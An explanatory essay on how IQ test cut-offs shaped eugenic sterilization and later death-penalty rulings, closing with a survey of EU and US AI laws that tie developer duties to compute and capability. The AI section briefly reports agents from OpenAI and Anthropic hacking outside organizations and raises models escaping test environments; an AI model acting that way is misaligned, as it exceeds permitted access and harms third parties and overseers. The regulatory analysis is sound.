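During the First World War, psychologists tested about 1.7 million American soldiers. The official report, which Robert Yerkes edited in 1921, converted the white draftees' results into mental ages and found an average of 13.08. Psychologists commonly classed adults with mental ages up to 12 as morons, and by that standard nearly half of the white draft was feeble-minded. Yet these men had been supporting themselves and their families, which the feeble-minded were by definition unable to do. Either the conversion from scores to mental ages was wrong, or a low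 mental age did not mean the same thing in an adult as in a child.

Some writers drew a third conclusion, that the nation was in decline. Walter Lippmann (1922), a journalist who had read Terman closely, replied in *The Mental Age Of Americans*, the first of six articles in *The New Republic*. He argued that an average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult, and compared the claim to saying that "the average mile was three quarters of a mile long". He also pointed out that the scale was based on guesses about which puzzles showed intelligence and on about a hundred Californian children for each age.

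His one mistake was to think that Binet, by placing each task at an age where about 65 to 75% of children passed it, had decided in advance to call at least a quarter of them backward. A child who fails some tasks for his own age can make up the credit on tasks for a higher age, and Binet had arranged the tasks so that the average child's mental age would match his actual age.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring responded to the alarm over test scores. He conceded that some competent army surgeons had scored low, suggested that they had acquired their skill relatively late, and warned against treating a test result as a judgement of someone's whole mind. That defence of the tests is reasonable, but it makes a score a weak basis for deciding whether a person can manage her life.

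Using the army average of 13.08 instead of 16 as the ordinary adult's mental age also raises Carrie's quotient by 13 points, to 69, one point under Terman's line. This is only a rough calculation, since the army used different tests, and she would still be well below the average soldier. But such a large change from the same answers shows how poorly anyone then knew what a normal adult would score.

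Even the choice between versions of Binet's scale could determine whether someone was labeled feeble-minded. Terman looked at 104 adults who scored between 12 and 14 on his revision, which put them above the usual limit for feeble-mindedness. Half of them scored below 12 on the version by Henry Goddard, the psychologist who had brought Binet's scale to America.

### Did the score fit Carrie?

Terman claimed that a child's quotient stays roughly constant, and his retests after two to five years supported this. If Carrie's quotient was 56 at 18, it should have been about 56 at 12, when her mental age would have been six years and nine months, the level of a child starting school. But Carrie had reached the sixth grade after five years of school, with lessons rated "very good".

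One of Terman's cases was a boy of 15 with a mental age of nine. After eight years of school, he was in the fifth grade but could not do fourth-grade work. Another, a girl of 14 with the same mental age, was doing unsatisfactory work in the fourth grade.

Terman might have blamed the school. He found that schools promoted dull children by age, so pupils with a mental age of nine were in every grade from the first to the seventh. He also found that teachers overrated pupils who were older than their classmates. This explanation fits Carrie poorly. She had moved up at the normal rate, so unless she started late, she was no older than her classmates.

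The testing is at least as likely to have been at fault. If Gould is right that nobody had tested her before her commitment in January 1924, the test took place between then and 10 September, when Priddy gave the board the result. Throughout that time she was either pregnant or had given birth within the previous six months. She had lost her home and her baby. Since leaving school she had spent several years doing housework, which would not have helped her with vocabulary or mental arithmetic. Terman told examiners to note fear and timidity, but to score persistent silence as failure in most cases.

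He also thought it "absolutely essential" to write down the person's answers in full wherever possible if anyone besides the examiner would use the results. The judge in Amherst heard only the total. With the answers, another psychologist could have rescored the test, or seen whether Carrie had tried and failed or had not replied.

Later accounts of her agree better with the school record than with the score. Lombardo, who met her when she was old, told Gould that she read newspapers daily and helped a more literate friend with crossword puzzles. He also said that mental health professionals who examined her late in life found her neither mentally ill nor retarded, the clinical term at the time. Gould reports no score from those examinations, and they took place decades later. They are still better evidence than a single undocumented total, because the state had alleged a lifelong mental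 defect, which would not have disappeared.

### What intelligence tests can predict

Terman's scale gave real information about children. He found a moderate correlation, .48, between pupils' intelligence quotients and teachers' rankings of their intelligence. He then looked for the cause of the disagreements and decided that the teachers were at fault.

Terman's check on individual tasks was also partly circular. He kept a task if children with high quotients passed it more often than children with low ones, and he wrote that a task that met this standard became "immune to theoretical criticisms". This method shows that the tasks are consistent with one another, but construct validity also requires evidence from outside the scale. Terman tended to explain that evidence away when it conflicted with his conclusions.

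Modern tests compare adults with other adults, and their scores are well established as predictors of some outcomes. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined results from about 105,000 pupils and estimated a correlation of .54 between intelligence scores and school grades. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of hiring research and estimated a correlation of about .31 with job performance. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that the scores account for, which is about 29% for grades and 10% for job performance. The scores can help a school decide which pupils need support. Clinicians use them, together with evidence of how a person copes with everyday life, to diagnose intellectual disability.

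Terman wrote that all feeble-minded people were "at least potential criminals" and that hardly anyone would dispute that every feeble-minded woman was a potential prostitute. His evidence came mostly from prisons and reformatories, where investigators had classed about 16 to 50% of inmates as feeble-minded. A forecast about Carrie required the share of people with low scores who commit crimes, but these figures give only the share of prisoners who had low scores. Terman also described a boy with an IQ of 77 who was "thoroughly dependable" and would probably make an excellent laborer.

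### From Carrie to her children

Even a perfect test of Carrie would not have shown what caused her score. Lippmann made this point in November 1922. In *Tests Of Hereditary Intelligence* (1922), he noted that the case for inherited intelligence began with an analogy to notorious families such as the Kallikaks, whose histories might reflect a bad social start. A week later, in *The Future For The Tests* (1922), he asked how psychologists whose observations began at the age of four could claim to measure what a child was born with. He wrote that this claim was "not a conclusion obtained by research".

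In *The Great Conspiracy*, Terman (1922) answered Lippmann with a sarcastic list of the intelligence testers' "dangerous" doctrines. Among them were that school prodigies are usually brighter than laggards, that college professors are more intelligent than janitors, and, last, that successful parents have children with better mental endowment, on average, than janitors do. The list made Lippmann look foolish for questioning the obvious, but the last claim was the one in dispute. The others do not support it, because professors may outscore janitors whatever the cause. Lippmann wrote a rejoinder in January 1923.

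In Terman's sample, the median quotient of children from the higher social classes was about 7 points above that of the middle group, and the median for the lower classes was about 7 points below. He attributed most of this to inborn ability, citing the children's school progress, the quality of their work and their teachers' rankings. All three confirm that the richer children did better, but a comfortable home could have produced the same results. He also compared older with younger children, and bright with dull children in the same family, which was a more sensible approach. He called for experiments on differences between racial groups but, without waiting for data, predicted in the same passage that the differences would prove enormous and innate.

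The Kallikak study, which DeJarnette described to the court, had deeper faults. It traced one line of descendants to a soldier and a girl he met at a tavern during the Revolutionary War, more than a century before Binet's scale existed, so nobody could have tested her. It traced the other line to the soldier and his wife, a "respectable girl of good family". The two lines therefore differed in money and upbringing as well as ancestry, and the study could not separate their effects.

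Laughlin's *Analysis of the Hereditary Nature of Carrie Buck* made a better argument from Carrie's early move to the Dobbs home. Adoption can help separate heredity from upbringing, though a single case proves little. But Carrie's school record suggests that she did quite well in the new home, and so did her daughter.

Vivian grew up with the same foster family and attended school for four terms before she died at eight. Gould obtained her report cards. In her first term she got D in mathematics and C, which the school defined as "good", in her other academic subjects. In her second she got mostly Bs and made the honor roll. She failed mathematics and spelling in the third and had to repeat that half of the second grade, but in her last term she got B in reading and spelling and C in her other academic subjects. These are an ordinary pupil's marks, whereas the seven-year-old girl Terman gave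 as an example of a quotient of 60 had tried the first grade twice and learned to read only a few words. Wilhelm, the social worker who had testified about the baby, later denied that she had ever examined Vivian or thought her feeble-minded.

### The single-gene theory

Many eugenicists, following Goddard, believed that a single recessive gene caused most feeble-mindedness. A child receives one copy of a gene from each parent, and under this theory only a child with two defective copies would be feeble-minded. People with one defective copy would be carriers, who have normal minds but may pass the defect on. Two feeble-minded parents would have only feeble-minded children. If a feeble-minded woman had children with a carrier, about half the children would be feeble-minded. If the man had no defective copy, all the children would be carriers and none would be feeble-minded.

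DeJarnette got this partly wrong. In the testimony that DocsTeach transcribes, he said that about a quarter of a feeble-minded woman's children by a normal man would probably be feeble-minded. Under the theory, the share would be zero or half, depending on whether the man was a carrier. Writers of the period often assumed that 1% of people were feeble-minded. On that assumption, if couples pair at random, the defective copy makes up 10% of all copies of the gene, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and about 18% of normal men are carriers. Each child of a feeble-minded woman and a normal man would have about a 9% chance of being feeble-minded. The Act required Carrie to be the "probable potential parent" of such children. Even if she had been feeble-minded and the theory had been true, the state would have needed to show that she was likely to choose a feeble-minded man or a carrier.

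The theory also implied that sterilization would work very slowly. Reginald Punnett, a British geneticist, published the objection in 1917. Most of the defective copies are in carriers, whom no intelligence test could identify. If nobody with two copies ever has children, and *q* is the initial share of defective copies, the share after *n* generations is:

*q* ÷ (1 + *nq*)

To reduce feeble-mindedness from 1% of the population to 0.1%, the share of defective copies must fall from 0.1 to about 0.0316, the square root of 0.001. Solving for *n* gives 21.6, so the reduction would take 22 generations, or about 550 years.

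Supporters of sterilization could fairly reply, as the statistician R. A. Fisher did in 1924, that the rate of feeble-mindedness would fall fastest at the start. It would drop from 1% to about 0.83% in the first generation, a fall of 17%, and by more if feeble-minded people tended to marry each other. But this assumes that the state stops every feeble-minded person in the country from having children, and DeJarnette guessed that institutions held no more than a fiftieth of them. If Virginia had sterilized that fiftieth before any of them had children, the rate in the next generation would have been about 0.996%.

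Geneticists have since abandoned the single-gene theory. Some rare conditions that cause intellectual disability follow Mendel's rules, but ordinary differences in intelligence involve thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, as well as schooling, health and upbringing. Goddard changed his mind about much of this. In 1928, the year after Carrie's sterilization, he wrote that morons were not incurable, that most did not need to live in institutions, and that there was little evidence that they were likely to have imbecile or idiot children.

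## How did sterilization boards and later courts treat test-score cut-offs?

States went on sterilizing people after Goddard published his change of mind in 1928. North Carolina passed a new sterilization law the next year and sterilized people into the 1970s, often on the basis of an IQ score. Officials there used 70 as a rough cut-off for feeble-mindedness but did not always follow it. The US Supreme Court has since considered the same cut-off in death-penalty cases, where a low score can protect a person from execution. States may use 70 in those cases, but they may not treat a single score just above it as final. In May 2026 the Court declined to decide how judges should combine several scores.

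### A board that rarely refused

Virginia could sterilize only inmates of its institutions. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)*, North Carolina's 1929 law also let counties approve and pay for operations on mentally disabled residents outside institutions. Surgeons had sterilized 49 people under the law when the state's supreme court struck it down in 1933 because it provided no proper notice, hearing or appeal. The legislature added these safeguards the same year and created a five-member Eugenics Board to decide on sterilization petitions. Its members included the attorney general, the welfare commissioner and the chief medical officers of two state institutions.

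Kaelber's *Eugenics/Sexual Sterilizations in North Carolina* describes hearings in which the head of an institution or a county welfare official acted as prosecutor and gave the Board a medical history signed by a doctor. Three Board members had to sign the order, and the person could appeal to the courts. Holmes had praised similar safeguards in Virginia. As late as 1976, North Carolina's supreme court held that the constitution did not entitle the person to an expert at public expense.

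The Board's table of its early meetings, reproduced in NCpedia, lists 236 new cases and 231 orders to operate, an approval rate of 98%. The Board sometimes held a case over and approved it at the next meeting, so outright refusals may have been even rarer. *North Carolina Eugenics Task Force Recommends $50,000 Reparations for Survivors* (2012), a blog post, puts the rate for the whole program at over 90%. These rates do not prove that the Board was careless, since officials may have brought only the cases they thought strongest, but the individual cases are stronger evidence that it was.

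North Carolina was the only state that let social workers propose people for sterilization, and they often relied on IQ tests. About 70% of the people sterilized up to 1963 were officially "mentally deficient". UPI (2011), citing the *Charlotte Observer*, reports that "feeble-minded" generally meant an IQ below 70. The American Conservative's *Eugenics in our time* describes a Mr. Holt, whose scores reached 73. A binding cut-off of 70, applied to his best score, would have spared him. As an adult he held three jobs at once, delivering newspapers, working in a grocery store and doing maintenance for a small city. Some of the people tested had spent more time picking cotton than in school, which would have lowered their scores whatever their ability.

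Kaelber also reports that officials especially feared women who seemed normal but did badly on IQ tests, because they thought these women's charm and conversation would help them find partners. On this reasoning, a woman's competence in daily life counted against her, when it should have cast doubt on the score.

After the Second World War, the program increasingly sterilized people living outside institutions, who made up 23% of those sterilized between 1937 and 1951 and 76% between 1952 and 1966. Welfare costs became a main concern, and the share of Black people among those sterilized rose from 23% in the 1930s and 1940s to 64% in the mid-1960s. In 1968 the state sterilized Elaine Riddick, who was 14 and had just had a baby after a rape. Her grandmother, who could not read, signed the consent form under a threat to her benefits. Carrie Buck, by her own account, had also been raped, and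 officials responded to both girls' pregnancies by sterilizing them.

### Why the totals differ

The Governor's Task Force's *Final Report to the Governor of the State of North Carolina* (2012) puts the number of people sterilized at nearly 7,600, though its table adds up to 7,528. Of these, 2,990 were between 10 and 19 years old. Kaelber reports over 8,000 operations approved and over 7,600 performed, so counting approvals as operations performed overstates the total. Some counts begin with the 1929 law and others with the Board in 1933. All omit operations that doctors and hospitals carried out without the Board's approval.

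Historians estimate that Virginia sterilized between about 7,300 and 8,300 people. Kaelber ranks North Carolina third in the country, behind Virginia and California, which sterilized about 20,000 people. If the lowest estimate for Virginia is correct, North Carolina would be second. The task force counted more than 60,000 documented sterilizations in as many as 33 states. The true national total must be higher, but nobody can say by how much.

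### What Skinner v. Oklahoma changed

In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down a sterilization law for the first time. The law, a 1935 Oklahoma statute, allowed the state to sterilize people convicted three times of felonies "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. Because the statute exempted embezzlement, the state could sterilize a man who repeatedly stole chickens but not a clerk who repeatedly embezzled the same amount.

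Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and held that sterilizing thieves but not embezzlers denied Skinner the equal protection of the laws. The state had no evidence that a tendency to steal was heritable and a tendency to embezzle was not. Because the right was so basic, Douglas required courts to examine such classifications strictly, a much more demanding standard than Holmes had applied in Buck v. Bell in 1927.

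Chief Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result in Skinner v. Oklahoma but objected mainly to the procedure. Oklahoma gave Skinner a hearing on whether the operation would harm his health, but not on whether his criminal tendencies were inheritable. The state had therefore not examined the link between the person and the predicted harm. That link was also the weakest part of the case against Carrie Buck, but Virginia had at least held a hearing on it, and Stone cited Buck v. Bell with approval.

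Douglas also distinguished Buck by repeating Holmes's point that releasing sterilized inmates would make room for others. Skinner therefore protected convicts from an arbitrary classification but did not stop the sterilization of people classed as feeble-minded. About two thirds of the operations in the North Carolina task force's table took place after June 1950.

### Repeal, apology and compensation

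The Supreme Court has never overruled Buck. It cited the case in Roe v. Wade in 1973 as an example of a limit on people's rights over their own bodies. In 2001, in Vaughn v. Ruoff, a federal appeals court cited Buck as support for the view that involuntary sterilization can be constitutional if it is a narrowly tailored means to a compelling end. The court still ruled for the woman in the case, who had a mild intellectual disability and said that state social workers had coerced her into the operation. A state that tried to revive Virginia's Act would probably lose, because Skinner treats procreation as a basic right and the theory of heredity behind the Act has collapsed. But a court would have to reach that result by distinguishing Buck or relying on later decisions.

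Legislatures did more than the Court to end the practice. Virginia repealed its Act in 1974, and its governor apologized in May 2002, on the 75th anniversary of Buck v. Bell. In 2015 the state agreed to pay each living victim $25,000. North Carolina abolished its board in 1977 but did not repeal its involuntary sterilization law until 2003. Under the law that replaced it, people who cannot consent may be sterilized only when it is medically necessary.

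North Carolina's governor had apologized in 2002, after the *Winston-Salem Journal* published a series on the program. A legislative committee proposed paying each survivor $20,000 in 2008, but the legislature provided no money. The task force proposed $50,000 each in 2012, when it thought 1,500 to 2,000 victims were still alive. In 2013 the legislature set aside $10 million to be shared among survivors. About 220 people qualified, so each received roughly $45,000. People whom county officials or hospitals had sterilized without the Board's approval got nothing, because the state had no record of ordering their operations.

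### A low score as protection

Intelligence scores still help decide whether a state may do something irreversible to a person, but a low score now helps prevent the act rather than justify it. In Atkins v. Virginia (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment. Daryl Atkins had abducted and shot a man. One psychologist put his IQ at 59, while another considered him to be of at least average intelligence.

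The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) summarizes the Court's reasons for banning these executions. Impaired intellect makes a person less blameworthy, which weakens the case for retribution, and less able to control his conduct, which weakens deterrence. Eighteen of the states with the death penalty had also already banned such executions. The Court drew on clinical definitions that require well below average intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills (adaptive functioning), and onset before age 18. It left the states to turn these criteria into law, and many chose an IQ of 70 as the cut-off for intellectual functioning.

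Florida applied that cut-off so rigidly that a prisoner who had not scored 70 or below could not present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores, between 71 and 80. In Hall v. Florida, in 2014, the majority wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number." The Court ruled that Florida had to take account of the test's margin of error and, if the margin around his scores included 70, let him present evidence about his life beyond the test.

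### How much a score of 71 can tell a court

Modern IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average, and about 2% of people score lower. To find the standard error of measurement, testers combine the standard deviation with the test's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1. If the reliability is 0.97, which is very high, the calculation is:

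15 × √(1 − 0.97) ≈ 2.6

A 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, so for a score of 71 it runs from roughly 66 to 76. The band is meant to capture the person's "true" score, which is only the average they would get over many tests.

If errors in either direction are equally likely, someone who scores 71 has about a 35% chance of having a true score of 70 or less. Accounting for the fact that more people have true scores just above 70 than just below it lowers the figure to about 23%, which is still a large risk to take with an execution. A prisoner who scores 69 has a band of roughly 64 to 74, which overlaps most of the band for a score of 71. Florida would have heard the rest of the evidence from the prisoner who scored 69 but not from the one who scored 71, even though a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

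In Hall, the Court did not specify how wide the band must be. With a standard error of 2.6, a band of one standard error either way lets a prisoner with a score of 72 pursue a claim, but not one with a score of 73. A 95% band extends this to scores of up to 75, so the choice of confidence level moves the practical cut-off by three points.

The standard error also accounts only for random error. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in the United States for much of the twentieth century, so a person who took a test with twenty-year-old norms might score about six points too high. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because the same outdated norms would inflate every score.

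Texas tried another way of narrowing the band. Bobby Moore scored 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The state's highest criminal court decided that his true score was probably in the upper part of the range, because he might have been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly. In Moore v. Texas (2017), the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and required the state court to consider his adaptive functioning. It also criticized Texas for using factors that reflected lay stereotypes of disability, such as whether a person could lie effectively. The Texas court had originally explained its approach by referring to Lennie, a character in *Of Mice and Men*.

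### Five scores above 70

The Supreme Court did not explain in *Hall* or *Moore* how to treat several scores. Joseph Smith, who murdered Durk Van Dam during a robbery in Alabama in 1997, had five: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) recounts that the trial judge called his case close. She noted that a score of 72 could reflect a true score of 69, and then considered Smith's school records, his family's testimony and three experts' opinions. Smith's school had classified him as "educable mentally retarded" in seventh grade, but he read at an eleventh-grade level. The judge found him intellectually disabled and set aside the death sentence.

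A federal appeals court agreed, and Alabama appealed. In its petition, set out in the Supreme Court's *Hamm, Commissioner AL DOC v. Smith* (2025), the state argued that the case "was not close" because no one could conclude from those five numbers that Smith's IQ was probably 70 or below. The Court heard argument in December 2025 and on 21 May 2026 dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. The ruling in Smith's favor therefore stands, but it sets no national rule. The Court did not announce the vote, but The New Republic infers a 5–4 split because four justices dissented.

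Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the case unsuitable because all the parties accepted that the Constitution prescribes no single formula for combining scores. She also noted that none of the experts at trial had used one and that Alabama had not asked the trial court to require one.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, published with the dismissal (Supreme Court, 2026), attacked the use of the lower end of the error range around a prisoner's lowest score. The appeals court had expressly denied using this rule when it reconsidered the case in 2024, but Alito was right about the statistics. Suppose a man's true score is 76 and each test has a standard error of 3. Each test then has about a 16% chance of producing a score of 73 or less, whose one-standard-error range reaches 70. If he takes five tests with independent errors, the chance that at least one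 does so is about 58%, and it rises with each further test.

Alabama suggested several methods, including relying only on the highest score. That score can be too high, since a man with a true score of 68 would have about a 77% chance of scoring above 70 at least once in five attempts. Alito argued that higher scores are more likely to be accurate, because anxiety, tiredness and lack of effort all lower a result. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities replied that when several scores are close to the cut-off, the true score may be lower than any of them.

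Sotomayor, following the association, attributed this to regression to the mean, which normally pulls estimates of a low score upward, towards 100. A better reason comes from the composite score, one of the methods that Alito endorsed. A composite treats several tests as a single long one. Few people are 25 points below average on five different tests, fewer than are 25 points below on any one of them, so the composite is lower than the simple average of the scores. For equally weighted tests it is:

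100 + *D* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *D* is the sum of the scores' differences from 100, which is −127 for Smith, *k* is the number of tests, and *r* is the average correlation between them. The results below assume a standard error of 3 on each test:

| Method | Smith's result | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of lowest score | 69 | not applicable |
| Median | 74 | not calculated |
| Average | 74.6 | not calculated |
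| Highest score | 78 | not calculated |
| Composite, correlation .9 | 73.5 | 70.8 to 76.3 |
| Composite, correlation .8 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 |

Alito would let a court reject a claim on the composite score alone if the score's error band stayed above 70. Smith would lose if the tests correlated at .9, but at .8 his scores alone could not decide the claim. Either correlation is plausible for good IQ tests. A formula makes the reasoning visible, but someone must still choose the formula and the numbers that go into it.

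### The case for a fixed line

Alito's main argument was about consistency. Without clear rules, he wrote, each case becomes a battle of experts, and a prisoner's life depends on which of them the judge believes. The trial judge had admitted that Smith's case largely came down to this. Two prisoners with the same scores may then get different results in different courtrooms, the kind of arbitrariness that the Court's death-penalty decisions since the 1970s have tried to prevent. Atkins itself replaced juries' case-by-case judgments with a categorical rule, which needs a boundary.

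A fixed cut-off is also predictable, so lawyers can advise their clients and states can tell which sentences will survive. Uncertainty can hurt prisoners too. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four test scores. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that he is likely to be executed even though experts for both the defense and the state had found him ineligible for execution.

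Sotomayor doubted that courts were as confused as Alito supposed. Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in twelve years in which courts evaluated several scores, and she saw no disagreement among the lower courts that needed settling. She also pointed out that Alito's proposals would not end disputes between experts, since he would let an expert judge where a prisoner's scores cluster. Applying a rule consistently has limited value if the rule treats small test errors as differences between people.

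Supporters of fixed rules also worry about manipulation. A prisoner facing execution has an obvious motive to do badly on a test, and relatives who describe his childhood may exaggerate his difficulties. A high score is much harder to fake, which is a fair reason to give it some weight. But a rigid cut-off does not remove the motive to cheat, and it gives the prisoner an exact score to aim for. Records from before the crime are a better safeguard. Smith's scores of 75 and 74 came from his schooldays, before he faced a death sentence.

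Alito and Sotomayor disagreed most deeply over what the score is for. Alito treated an IQ of 70 or below as something Smith had to prove. On that view, showing that his IQ "could be" 69 is not enough, and his trouble with bank accounts and groceries is irrelevant because it cannot lower a test score. Sotomayor treated the scores as evidence of intellectual functioning, alongside evidence of what Smith could do. The American Psychological Association supported her view of clinical practice. Alito answered that legal categories need not follow clinical ones, and that details such as whether a man cooked his own food have little to do with how much punishment he deserves. That is a reasonable objection to the clinical definition, but it also applies to IQ scores, which do not measure blame.

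The consequences of error favor Sotomayor's approach in close cases. A court that wrongly finds a prisoner disabled normally leaves him in prison for life, but one that wrongly finds him not disabled may let the state kill him. The same reasoning would have required Virginia to allow for error in the other direction, because there a low score supported sterilization, which was irreversible. With a standard error of 2.6, a state that wanted the whole 95% band to lie below 70 would need a score of 64 or less to sterilize someone. Carrie Buck's quotient was about 56 by Terman's method, which would have met that standard, but a rough recalculation from the army's average gives 69, which would not. Allowing for chance error protects people near the cut-off, but it could not have corrected a badly run test or a false theory of heredity.

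## Which laws in force tie an AI developer's duties to what its model can do?

None of the main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States requires a developer to stop because of a benchmark score alone, whereas an IQ score of 71 was once enough to end a prisoner's claim in Florida. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Test results can put a model in a class that carries extra duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a company to take a model off the European market, though no score automatically leads to that request.

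California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. Whether these laws apply depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and most of their duties fall only on companies with large revenues. The model's capabilities matter later, when the developer must test the model against limits the developer has chosen. Federal bills that would go further have not become law.

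| Law | In force in December 2026? | Training compute | Annual revenue | Role of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Over 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | No trigger | "High-impact capabilities" bring extra duties |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for most duties | Developer sets its own thresholds |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Due to start January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Much as in California |
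| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027, main duties 2028 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for most duties | Much as in California, with yearly audits |

Governments can also act outside these laws. In June 2026, the United States blocked two Anthropic models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German technology site. The article does not link the blocks to a test score.

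### How the EU decides that a model is risky

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act names no benchmark and sets no score. The standard is relative to the most advanced models, so it rises whenever a better model appears. Virginia's 1916 statute required an intelligence test but likewise set no passing score.

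A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, proposes a way to fill the gap. It would combine models' scores on a diverse set of benchmarks using principal components analysis, which condenses many correlated scores into one or a few numbers. Psychologists have long derived a general intelligence score from separate tests in much the same way. The study currently has no legal force, but if the Commission adopted the method and chose a cut-off, a combined benchmark score would determine which models carry the extra duties.

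Officials can check a model's training compute more easily than its capabilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach that total. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations falls further short of the definition as better models appear. The law still presumes that it qualifies until the Commission raises the threshold, which Article 51 requires it to do when necessary.

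A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, explains that the deadline is early because companies plan their training runs and allocate the compute in advance. The duty to notify can therefore arise before there is a finished model to test.

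The provider may send arguments with the notification, but *Article 52*, in the same edition, requires it to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that are too weak. The presumption is rebuttable, but the provider can dispute only whether the model's capabilities create systemic risk, not whether the model meets the capability requirement. A company whose expensive model had turned out mediocre would presumably still offer its low benchmark scores as evidence. If it had to notify before training ended, it could offer only forecasts.

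The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Article 90*, in the Commission's edition, lets the panel send an alert when it suspects a concrete risk. *Annex XIII*, as copied by the compliance firm Prighter, lists the criteria for designation. The list begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. Later criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

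The number of users does not measure a model's ability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, argues that a widely used model can create systemic risk, for instance by spreading its biases, even if it is much less capable than the leading models. A popular model with modest scores could therefore fall into the same class as a much more capable one. The Annex does not specify how the Commission should weigh the criteria against each other.

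A provider must wait six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment, and must then give "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers this route only for models that the Commission has designated, and does not mention models that entered the class through the compute presumption.

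### The power to recall a model

A provider can still release a model classified as having systemic risk, but Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay.

Under *Article 93* (Commission's edition), the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Only a request to reduce a risk requires that an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU.

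The clause on recall contains no such condition. Read literally, it allows a recall without any evaluation and also allows the Commission to do nothing about a model with alarming results. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate to their aim.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider. Cornelißen describes this as a power to order them, which is close to the practical effect, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that refuses. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. Before any request, the Commission's AI Office may talk to the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's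 promises binding and close the matter.

Even a recall would only remove one model from the EU market. The company could still train new models and sell the recalled one elsewhere.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028 but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

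So far the Commission seems to have relied on its power to request information under *Article 91* (in its edition of the AI Act). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also recall models "in extreme cases".

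Regnier was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The agents' actions, rather than test scores, prompted these inquiries.

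By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 93. In November, an open letter summarized by Uuk urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests that the signatories knew of no such steps. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, but Cornelißen does not present this as a formal evaluation under the Act. *Article 92* (the Commission's edition) provides the power to carry out formal evaluations, and the law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedures for them on 20 July.

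Euronews asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. It may not, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If that exemption is read broadly, the Commission could do little about a dangerous ability during a developer's internal tests, which is often when such an ability is first discovered. The early notification rule suggests a narrower reading, because that rule would make little sense if a provider's duties began only at release.

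The AI Office may also be too small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by Pour Demain that the office's projected staff and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain was also one of the organizations behind the open letter, so it is not neutral.

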